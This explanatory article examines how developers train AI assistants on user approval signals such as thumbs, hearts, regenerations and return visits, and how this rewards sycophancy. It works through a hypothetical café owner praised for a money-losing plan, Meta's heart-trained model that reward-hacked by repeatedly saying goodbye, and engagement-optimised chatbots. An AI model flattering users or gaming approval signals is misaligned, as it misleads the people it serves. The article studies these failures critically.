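# User Approval as a Standard for AI Alignment, and the Sycophancy It Rewards

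## What user approval signals are and how developers use them

A user approval signal is any recorded action that the developer of an AI assistant treats as a sign that a user liked or disliked a response. Explicit feedback is given deliberately, such as by pressing a thumbs-up, adding a heart or picking one of two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer interprets, such as asking for a new answer, continuing the chat or returning the next day. Developers train models on these signals and consult them when deciding which version of a model to release.

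In a hypothetical case, a woman tells an assistant that she will put her savings into a café selling coffee at $1 a cup. Each cup will cost her $1.30, but she expects to make up the difference on volume. In one answer, the assistant calls the plan bold and offers to draft a launch announcement. In another, it points out that she loses 30 cents on every cup, so a busier café would lose money faster. She gives the first answer a thumbs-up.

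The developer's log records the café owner's click as one positive mark, identical to the mark another user left on a correct tax calculation. Real users do not always choose as she did. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded three collections of human choices between answers, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Clicks like the café owner's can happen, and a developer who relies on clicks needs some way to know how often they do.

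### From base model to assistant

Developers start with a base model, which pre-training on a very large body of text has made good at continuing a passage. They then train it further to turn it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's sequence. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses to prompts, one or more reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

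No team of people could score every response that this process generates, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a response would be rated. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, lay out the usual data. Each record holds a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label for the response that a person preferred. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r(x, y). A common way to fit it, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a person picks the first response:

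P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. A thumbs-up or heart on a single response provides no pair to compare, so the reward model can instead estimate the probability that a response will get that reaction, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did with heart reactions at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

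The reward model then scores responses that no person has seen. If enough users approve of praise for plans that are bound to fail, the model also gives high scores to praise for other such plans, because its training data include users' choices but not their reasons.

User approval is usually one of several reward signals. OpenAI considers whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules and liked by users, and it notes that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The same thumbs-up data might therefore have little effect in one training run and strongly affect how a model behaves in another.

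### End users and annotators

Traditionally, developers or data companies have paid annotators to choose between answers to other people's prompts. Annotators usually follow written guidelines. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI presented the first draft of a document on how its models should behave, and said it intended to use the document as guidelines for the trainers who work on human feedback. An annotator comparing the two café answers would judge which one better fits such guidelines. The café owner has no guidelines to follow, and she may want a sound business, reassurance, or a launch announcement by Friday. Nobody can tell from her thumbs-up which of these she thought she was getting.

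Because it is her money, she has more reason than any annotator to want the arithmetic right. But it is also her plan, so the correction stings her as it wouldn't sting an annotator. She also clicks within seconds, long before seeing the café's accounts could change her mind.

Users do know things that annotators don't. Cai and Li call them the best experts on responses to their own queries, and they note that as prompts become more varied, more of them may cover topics that annotators do not know. What worries Cai and Li is attention. A company can check its annotators by slipping in questions with known answers, or by repeating a question to see whether the verdict changes. Neither check works on users, who decide for themselves what to ask and have no obligation to answer twice. Cai and Li model the problem with two quantities: p, the share of people who would prefer the first response,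 and η (eta), a user's attentiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. The user picks the first response with probability

1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

At η = 1 the user chooses as the wider population would, and at η = 0 the user chooses at random. A user who picks one model's answers 60% of the time could therefore be a careful user (η = 1) when 60% of people prefer that model, or a careless one (η = 0.2) when everybody does. To tell these cases apart, Cai and Li draw the two responses from two different models, separately estimate how often the stronger one wins, and filter out the users whose choices look random. This removes only carelessness, and the café owner may have read both answers closely. If most people share her taste for praise, the formula treats her as a perfect annotator.

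Ratings from paid annotators can be unreliable too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotation responses aren't preferences, because people often answer without having an opinion or form one on the spot. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for this kind of training.) When they filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Developers who switch from user feedback back to paid annotators can set guidelines and supervise the work, but some of the ratings they train on may still be noise.

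Developers want user signals because they are cheap, plentiful and come from the people the product serves. People produce them while using the product, so they are close to free, whereas the full-time annotation teams at the major companies are costly and hard to expand. A popular assistant also generates more of them than any such team could. Han and colleagues put the most weight on where the signals come from. They argue that training on annotators' choices optimises for preferences that researchers defined, and that real users often have different goals and values. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue more narrowly that developers should train and evaluate a model on data that represent its users' preferences when those users need to agree with its decisions, such as which main points to pick out for a summary.

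### Reward, release test and definition

Developers can put approval to three uses, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

When developers use approval as a reward during training, the model becomes more likely to give responses resembling the ones people liked. They can also use approval as a release test, which doesn't change the model but helps them decide whether to release it to the public. For this they usually run an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to different versions and compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A reward model can also stand in for live users by scoring a candidate model's answers to stored prompts before anyone outside the company uses it. Finally, approval can serve as the definition of good behaviour, in which case users' approval is all that is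 needed to show that a model behaves well.

OpenAI and the Meta group both accept user approval for training models and screening releases, but not as the standard of good behaviour. Han and colleagues trained against their reward model and recommended it, alongside other checks, for screening releases. Yet they write that they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction, and they call the heart reaction a practical proxy. OpenAI used approval for both purposes in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. It sets its standard of good behaviour in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

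In an example from the 2024 draft, a developer has set the assistant up as an algebra tutor that gives hints and never full solutions. The student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The draft's ideal response is another hint. A student who only wanted the homework finished would plausibly press thumbs-down, and if approval defined good behaviour, the hint would be a failure.

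Other combinations are coherent too. A developer might use thumbs-up data in A/B tests but not in training, reasoning that training can teach a model tricks that raise the score, and that the score is more likely to remain a good measure if nobody trains on it. This protection is only partial, because picking the best-liked of twenty candidate models also selects for whatever makes models liked. Another developer might give approval a small weight in training and leave the release decision to expert reviewers and factual tests. Someone could even hold that users are the final judges of their assistants and still refuse to train on their clicks, because a click is a poor record of what a person thinks on reflection.

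Evidence against one use therefore does not necessarily count against the others. If thumbs-up data favour flattery, that is a serious problem for using approval as a reward, but it is a problem for using approval as a definition only if we already judge flattery bad by some other standard.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction or qualification. An assistant that agrees with the café owner after she works out that her price is below her cost is correct. It is polite if it thanks her for setting out the figures clearly and then tells her about the thirty cents, and warm if it tells her that anyone would be nervous about risking their savings and then goes through the figures with her. The answer that called her plan bold was sycophantic because it praised the plan instead of doing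 the arithmetic.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn a similar distinction into a rule with three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves.
2. The response shifts toward that cue, whether by open agreement, by groundless praise or by proceeding as if a doubtful premise were true.
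3. The shift damages what they call epistemic integrity: the response loses factual grounding, for instance, or drops a caveat that it needed.

In one of their examples, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and that a paper's introduction is already clear enough for a top conference. One response mentions the introduction's strengths and suggests checking before submission whether it motivates the problem. The other agrees that the advisor is probably too cautious and recommends against spending much time on revision. Both responses acknowledge the user's view, but only the second meets the third condition.

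In a pilot, three annotators applied the rule to 48 items. Their agreement on the final label was 0.67 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is respectable for a concept this hard to define, though the sample was small and many cases are debatable. In one such case, from OpenAI's 2024 draft, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the assistant has already mentioned the scientific consensus. The draft's ideal reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, and it marked a firm correction as the worse answer. One rater might say that the assistant had already stated the fact and didn't need to repeat it, while another might say that it backed down under pressure.

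*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that agreement and praise can also occur separately. An assistant could tell the café owner that her plan will fail but that she is a brilliant entrepreneur.

The word "sycophancy" comes from the Greek for "fig" and "to reveal", and in Athens it came to describe people who used false accusations for personal advantage. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that the word implies an attempt to win a person's approval, while the studies they reviewed did not measure how people perceive the responses. Those studies asked a model "Are you sure?", gave it a user persona or inserted misleading keywords, and then scored how its answers changed. For studies that don't measure perception, Batzner and colleagues would prefer a term such as "agreeableness bias".

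*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) has since measured it. Across three studies, 877 participants read conversations between a person and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The ratings separated into three dimensions: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants tended to think well of chatbots that seemed excited and badly of obsequious ones, and their views of uncritical agreement were mixed. But they were reading somebody else's conversation, and the user may not see what a bystander sees. A definition that required the user to notice the flattery would exclude the café owner, who took it for good advice.

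Specialists also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. Most counted giving way to a user's claims as sycophancy, and most counted flattery, but they disagreed about deference shown through tone, softened feedback or the avoidance of criticism. Benchmarks also measure different behaviors. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval, which tests whether a model gives in to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least.

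## Choosing which user actions to count

An assistant's interface has no button for reporting sycophancy or good advice, so the developer has to decide which other user actions, such as clicking a thumb or heart or sending another message, to treat as evidence about an answer. At Meta, Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, correlated with long-term satisfaction and had an obvious sentiment, though they admit that the selection often begins with "vibes". These requirements are sensible, but a signal could meet all of them and still be a poor measure of whether the advice was good.

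The table below compares eight user actions, with rates from very different settings. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, analysed compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put one prompt to two anonymous models and can vote for the better answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 models. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites the figure for code, which comes from a deployment of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at the company ZoomInfo. The rates are only a rough guide, because people who visit a site to compare chatbots probably rate answers more readily than people trying to finish a letter.

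| User action | What it records | What else could cause it | How common it is | What a model could learn by maximising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A deliberate verdict on one answer | Unwelcome news, mood, the way the text appeared | At least one in 13% of compar:IA conversations | To please the people who rate |
| Heart | Warm feeling about one answer | A goodbye, an emotional topic | About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages | A warmer tone |
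| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user prefers | Formatting, length, delivery | A final vote in 36% of compar:IA conversations | To look better than the answer beside it |
| Regeneration | A request for another answer | Curiosity, hope for a different verdict | Varies by product; typed repeats made up 37 of 101 feedback cases in LMSYS chats | To avoid answers that people want to replace, true ones included |
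| Accepting or editing text | Whether the user kept the output | Habit, haste, personal taste | Developers at ZoomInfo accepted about a third of suggestions | Short, predictable suggestions |
| Complaint or thanks in the next message | The user's own words about the answer | A mistaken complaint, politeness | In 77 of 223 LMSYS chats | To give way to complaints |
| Conversation length | How many messages the user sent | An unsolved problem, a fast server | Available for every chat; 22% of compar:IA conversations had a second question | To keep the chat going |
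| Return visit | Whether the user came back | Habit, loneliness, a recurring task | Available for every user | To become a habit |

### Ratings and side-by-side choices

OpenAI has written that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", but it can be hard to tell what, as an accident of engineering on compar:IA shows. To save money, the site stored earlier answers. When a visitor typed a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to show a new answer as the model wrote it or a stored one, which typically filled the screen in a third of a second.

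Chen and colleagues found 265 stored texts that had won or lost votes both when visitors watched them appear gradually and when they appeared all at once. On average, a text won 57% of its votes when shown gradually and 29% when shown instantly. Voters were also more likely to mark the instant version as superficial or incorrect, although the words were the same. Instant answers also received 62% fewer thumbs-up and 86% more thumbs-down than fresh answers to the same prompt.

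Ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers eligible for the draw, and many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other products. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a vote, or the reason a voter ticks, as a judgment of the text alone. A developer can remove this distortion by delivering every answer in the same way, but tone and length are harder to deal with because they are part of the answer.

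Side-by-side choices have an advantage over thumbs because the same user judges both answers to the same question in the same mood, so a bad mood doesn't count against only one of them. But the comparison still depends on which answers the user is shown. If both answers praise the café owner's plan, her choice between them contains no information about the thirty cents.

### Regeneration

Suppose the café owner gets the answer about the thirty cents and presses the regenerate button. She may have thought the arithmetic was wrong, been curious how else the assistant might put it, or hoped for an answer more favorable to her plan. The log entry is the same in each case. If the developer labels every regenerated answer as a failure, training will push the model to stop mentioning the thirty cents, even if she regenerated the answer only because she wanted a more favorable one.

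Typed requests for another answer have the same ambiguity. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) has a category for users who try again without explaining what was wrong. One person asked for prompts to generate phone wallpaper, then repeated the request with the word "Best" added, which suggests disappointment. Another, after receiving two lists of summer-camp themes, typed "give me 20 more". That person may have found the lists dull or liked them enough to want more.

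The developer can narrow down why users regenerate answers by looking at what they do next. If a user reads three versions and carries on from the original, the original was probably fine. If users regenerate answers that contain a correction and settle on versions without one, they are using the button to get a different verdict. An A/B test also helps a little. Users of both models should be about equally likely to regenerate out of curiosity, so a lower regeneration rate for one model would reflect something about its answers, although that could be either accuracy or agreeableness.

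### Accepted and edited code

Code editors provide a cleaner setting. The assistant proposes code, and the programmer presses tab to accept it. The log can also record refusals, provided that the tool's makers define refusal carefully. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a cancellation only when the programmer presses escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. Someone who keeps typing hasn't cancelled the suggestion, and may not have read it.

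Users may also change a suggestion after accepting it. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) reports 71 "slow accepts", in which students typed out a suggestion by hand, and in 53 of them the student changed the code immediately afterwards. Such an edit can be more useful than a click because it contains the version the person wanted, but it can also be a matter of taste, such as a different variable name.

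In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams therefore also track how many accepted characters are still in the file later. This gives bad code some time to fail. Most chat answers are never tested this way. The nearest equivalent for the café would be to check its accounts a few months after the conversation.

Even in code, the interface and the user affect the signal. When the Copilot teams stopped the editor from showing suggestions that the programmer had already ignored, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, with no change to the model. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that programmers who had accepted a larger share of past suggestions tended to accept more of the new ones. A high acceptance rate might therefore reflect good code or programmers who readily accept suggestions.

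An assistant can reduce dismissals just by suggesting less. The Copilot teams think making no suggestion is sometimes the right response, so they need other measures to tell whether an assistant is holding back appropriately or failing to help. In one comparison, dismissals fell by about 10% with a new model and editor settings, but the estimates for accepted and retained characters also fell. None of these changes was statistically significant after the teams corrected for multiple comparisons, but a fall in dismissals alongside a fall in accepted and retained characters is the pattern to watch for.

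### Thanks and complaints in the next message

Users often comment on an answer without using a rating button. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 101 pieces of feedback in 223 LMSYS chats, which remained after they removed offensive and non-English chats from an initial 300. Users repeated or rephrased a request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, pointed out an error and how to fix it 18 times, and pointed out an error without saying how to fix it 13 times. Only nine comments were positive. The researchers' explanation is that users may get a better answer by correcting a model but gain nothing by thanking it.

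A million chats are too many to read by hand, so the researchers had a language model find the feedback. Of the passages it flagged, 43% matched the human annotations, and it found 58% of what the humans had marked. The researchers then trained models on about 8,400 answers that had apparently drawn praise. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the largest trained model to its untrained version in 78% of comparisons. A control model trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats won 75%, so most of the gain came from training on chats, whether or not they had drawn praise.

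*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared praise in LMSYS, where people come to test models, with praise in WildChat, where people got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs. The WildChat prompts that led to praise were of higher quality, on average, than other prompts. On LMSYS they were of the lowest quality, and many were attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its safety rules. Some users said "good job" to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded praise in both collections would therefore be rewarding rather different things.

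Training on this feedback gave Liu and colleagues mixed results. They first trained models toward answers that users had praised and away from those that users had complained about. One model trained on LMSYS data fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, while another trained on WildChat data rose from −19.0 to 11.7. They also had a stronger model rewrite each criticised answer in light of the user's complaint, and trained on the rewrites. On short questions written for testing, rewrites from WildChat helped both models more than answers the stronger model wrote from scratch, but rewrites from LMSYS did so for only one of the two. On WildBench, rewrites from either collection did worse than the answers written from scratch for both models.

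Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the tests were at fault. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), they had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. In real chats, including the complaint raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model, and from 26% to 53% for a small one. For cases where only the revision made with the complaint worked, they gave a judge model both revisions but not the complaint. The judge picked the successful revision in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

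This is a good reason to distrust a judge that hasn't heard from the user, but it is weaker evidence that the complaints were right. For real chats, the researchers counted a problem as fixed when the revision did what the user had asked, which they acknowledge is only an approximation. The automatic verdicts also agreed poorly with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance). If the café owner replies that the assistant is wrong and volume will make up the difference, a revision that gives in would count as a fix. In a cleaner test, the researchers planted known errors in correct answers. Feedback helped there too, but the simulated users always complained about a real error.

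Correct complaints can also mislead a model. In one of the study's examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should be vegan. The correction helps that user, but a model that learned from it to make every pasta recipe vegan would be worse for most people. A model that screened the complaints classified only 47.9% as containing a lesson that applied to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer mostly confirmed its classifications.

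### Conversation length and return visits

A conversation may run long because the user is absorbed in it or because a tax question took five attempts to answer. Liu and colleagues found that complaints are common in later messages, so a count of messages is partly a count of failures. Waiting time also affects length. On compar:IA, each doubling of the wait for the first pair of answers lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points.

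The best-known early attempt to optimise for engagement came from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used a version of GPT-J, a tiny model by current standards, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. The chatbot, which was not itself trained on user feedback, drafted several replies to each message. A reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. The researchers built one reward model to predict whether the user would keep chatting, another to predict whether the user would accept a reply without pressing retry, and a third to predict both. They randomly assigned new users to one of these versions or to a chatbot with no reward model, and followed them for 30 days.

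| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. "Engagement" is therefore too vague a target, since a developer can raise one kind much more than another.

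Irvine and colleagues labelled the last reply or last few replies in each conversation as unengaging, assuming these had driven the user away. That might make sense for an entertainment app, and entertainment was their stated aim. But in a conversation about tax, the last reply is often the one that answered the question.

Meta also looked at return visits, but used them to choose between signals. Han and colleagues tested whether new users' reactions on their first day predicted being active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors including how many prompts they had sent and how often they had generated images. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

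Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of new users would otherwise stay, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 0.72, which means about 41.9% would stay. The same calculation gives 41.2% for thumbs-up and 38.3% for thumbs-down. These differences are modest even though the change in behaviour is large, given that the average message has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a heart.

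The correlation is a reasonable argument for using hearts rather than thumbs to predict who will come back, but it doesn't show that hearts track benefit to the user. People who already like the assistant may both leave hearts and return, whatever it tells them, and controlling for the number of prompts won't remove that effect. The analysis also compares users, while training has to compare answers. People who leave hearts could return more often even if the answers they marked weren't the ones that helped them.

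Whether users return also doesn't show whether they benefited. The café owner who hears that her plan is bold has good reason to come back tomorrow for help with the menu. If she hears about the thirty cents, she may drop the plan, keep her savings and have nothing more to ask. To find out which answer is better for users like her, a developer would have to assign the two kinds of answer at random and measure something outside the app, such as what happened to their savings.

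### Silence and the people who rate

If users heart 0.1% of messages, a million messages produce 1,000 hearts and 999,000 blanks. Meta labelled hearts as 1 and blanks as 0. Suppose users liked 400,000 of those messages, were indifferent to 500,000 and disliked 100,000. The zeros would then include 399,000 messages that users liked, along with the 600,000 they didn't. Meta raised the share of hearts in its training data to 10%, which gives a model more positive examples to learn from but doesn't show which of the blanks users liked.

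If only pleased users leave hearts, what the reward model is estimating is a product:

P(heart) = P(user is pleased) × P(user leaves a heart, given that they are pleased)

If half of users are pleased with a comforting chat and one in 200 of those leaves a heart, the chance of a heart is 0.25%. If nine in ten are pleased with a tax answer but only one in 2,000 of those thinks to leave one, the chance is 0.045%. The chat scores more than five times as high, even though the tax answer pleased far more users. Han and colleagues did find hearts concentrated in emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation.

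This matters less if the developer only compares answers to the same prompt, because users' habits around a topic then affect both answers about equally and mostly cancel out. Differences caused by the answers themselves don't cancel out. For example, users are more likely to react with a heart to a fond goodbye than to a correct deduction.

The developer could instead ignore replies with no feedback and use only explicit likes and dislikes. The data would then describe only the users who give feedback, and how satisfied they seem can depend heavily on how the feedback is collected. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings were the maximum four stars. In the LMSYS chats, 92 of the 101 typed comments were requests for clarification, repeats or complaints. The products and users differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but neither set of feedback looks representative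 of how people feel about chatbots.

Because so many of the scores are perfect, the low ones may be more informative. Chai's reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, but the models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%.

Asking for feedback more insistently may not help. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) warns that people who see no benefit in giving feedback may skip it, and that those who can't avoid the request may answer meaninglessly. Developers can instead limit each person's influence by averaging that person's ratings before combining them with everyone else's. If one enthusiast leaves 50 hearts and 50 other people leave one each, this reduces the enthusiast's share of the data from half to 1/51. No weighting can recover the opinion of someone who never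 rates anything, such as a café owner who got bad news from the AI, closed the app and took its advice.

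## Training a model on user approval

To turn users' hearts into a training signal for a large model, Han and colleagues first trained a small model to predict which responses would get hearts. They then trained an assistant to score well on that prediction as well as on helpfulness and safety, and ran a live A/B test to see how users behaved.

### Predicting a heart

The reward model's training set had a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's response and a label s, which was 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. The researchers took Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion adjustable parameters, and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs p, the estimated probability of a heart. Training then reduced the binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a predicted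 probability fits what happened:

loss = −[s × log p + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

If the model predicted a 0.1 probability that a response would get a heart, and it got one, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. A prediction of 0.5 would have given a loss of 0.69. If the response didn't get a heart, a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of only 0.11. Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches how often similar responses got hearts.

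Meta had raised the share of hearts in the data from 0.1% to 10%, so these probabilities are too high to take literally. In principle, the increase doesn't change how the responses rank, because it multiplies every response's odds by the same factor, about 111.

Han and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. Given one response with a heart and one without, the model ranked the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But the two responses usually come from different conversations, so a model could do well on this test by giving higher scores to the kinds of chat that attract hearts, even if it can't identify the better of two answers to the same question.

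The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had chosen between pairs of answers. They kept one answer from each pair, labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not, and trained a reward model on these single answers. The model picked the preferred answer in new pairs with an accuracy only 3% below that of a model trained on full pairs. This is encouraging, but annotators had judged every answer in this dataset, whereas most of Meta's zeros came from users who had moved on without rating the answer.

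Two weaknesses of the heart model matter more for sycophancy. It was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely heart one. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers left them in and relied on a separate safety reward.

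### The training objective

The assistant started as Llama 3 70B. Developers usually train such a model to raise its rewards while penalising it for drifting too far from where it began. With several rewards, the general objective is to maximise

Σₖ wₖ × E[rₖ(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here rₖ is the score from one reward model, wₖ is its weight, and E is an average over prompts x and the assistant's responses y. π₀ is the starting model and π is the model in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. For each response π writes, take the logarithm of how many times more likely π is than π₀ to write it, then average over responses. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards high-scoring text that is barely grammatical.

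Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the version with a single reward r, along with its best possible solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Because of the exponential, small differences in reward can produce large differences in behaviour. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to call the café owner's plan bold or to tell her about the thirty cents. The heart model scores the first answer 0.08 and the second 0.03, β is 0.01, and the two answers earn the same reward otherwise. If hearts have a weight of 0.1, the bold answer becomes e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as the other, a split of 62% to 38%. With a weight of 0.3, the split is 82% to 18%. The scores are made up, but they show how the same gap can produce a slight or a strong preference for the bold answer, depending on β and the weight on hearts, neither of which users see.

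The example assumes that no other reward separates the two answers, which is possible because Meta ran its three objectives on separate sets of prompts. The helpfulness model, which the researchers had trained on annotators' choices, scored answers to instruction and reasoning prompts. The safety model scored answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful output, and the heart model scored answers to prompts from real users of Meta AI. The helpfulness model should prefer the arithmetic, but it would not score either answer if the café owner's message were in the heart set. Only the drift penalty and whatever the assistant had learned from the other two sets would then limit the flattery.

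Han and colleagues chose this arrangement because they found it important to use reward models on the kind of prompt they were built for, where they are most reliable. They also found that heart scores tended to rise with helpfulness and fall with safety.

For each prompt, the assistant wrote four candidate responses, the relevant reward model picked the best, and an update made similar responses more likely. The researchers repeated this for roughly 10,000 steps, which took a day or two on 256 high-end processors. They trained three versions, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was zero in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" version.

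### What changed in the assistant

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live heart rate, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
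| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as about 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so only the gaps between them are meaningful. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, and the moderate version's gap of 0.07 means about 52%. This conversion from averages is rough, but it suggests that annotators would notice the loss across many answers and could easily miss it in a single one.

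The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Response length hardly changed. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline expresses sympathy and asks what is on their mind. The higher-scoring response expresses the same sympathy, says that tough times are temporary and lists some resources, but doesn't ask what is on the user's mind. In another example, a user greets the assistant partway through a conversation, and the assistant replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

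The aggressive version sometimes got stuck saying goodbye. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and trace it to the training data, in which users often gave a heart as they were leaving. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

However, the goodbyes can't explain much of the increase in hearts. If "bye" doubled the chance of a heart in the live test, raising its share of responses by two percentage points would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, and the warmer tone is the obvious candidate. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

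The heart model's predictions held up with real users, so the assistant had not simply fooled it. Before training on hearts, the researchers had used the heart model to score ten other versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts that Meta had recorded in A/B tests. None of those versions had been trained directly for hearts, so the relationship might have broken down once a model was trained that way. But the version with the highest predicted score still got the most hearts from real people. The assistant's habit of saying goodbye too soon is therefore a problem with using hearts as a goal, and a more accurate predictor of hearts wouldn't fix it.

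### Reading the A/B test

Each version answered at least a million prompts. Users gave the baseline about 1,000 hearts per million responses (0.1%) and the aggressive version about 1,280 (0.128%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 187 to 374 extra hearts per million responses. The moderate version received about 97 more hearts per million than the baseline, with an interval of 7 to 187.

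These intervals are probably too narrow. Meta randomly assigned users to versions, but the calculation treats prompts as independent, as if each came from a different user. One user may leave dozens of hearts, and a few more such users in one group would shift its total. If this clustering raised the variance of the estimate by more than about 17%, the moderate version's result would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level. The aggressive version's result would remain significant unless the variance increased ninefold.

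Even a perfect confidence interval would only show how confident Meta can be that the change in the model raised the share of responses that got a heart, not whether users were better off. The extra 280 hearts could have come from people the assistant comforted on a bad day, or from people like the café owner, whom it praised instead of doing the arithmetic. The test offers no evidence about whether the 998,720 responses without a heart got better or worse. The fall in the helpfulness score is a reason to worry that they got worse, although that score is only a prediction of what annotators would say.

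### Learning from thumbs without pairs

Many methods for training on preferences need two answers to the same prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular one, adjusts the assistant without a reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO cannot use a thumbs-up, because the user saw only one answer.

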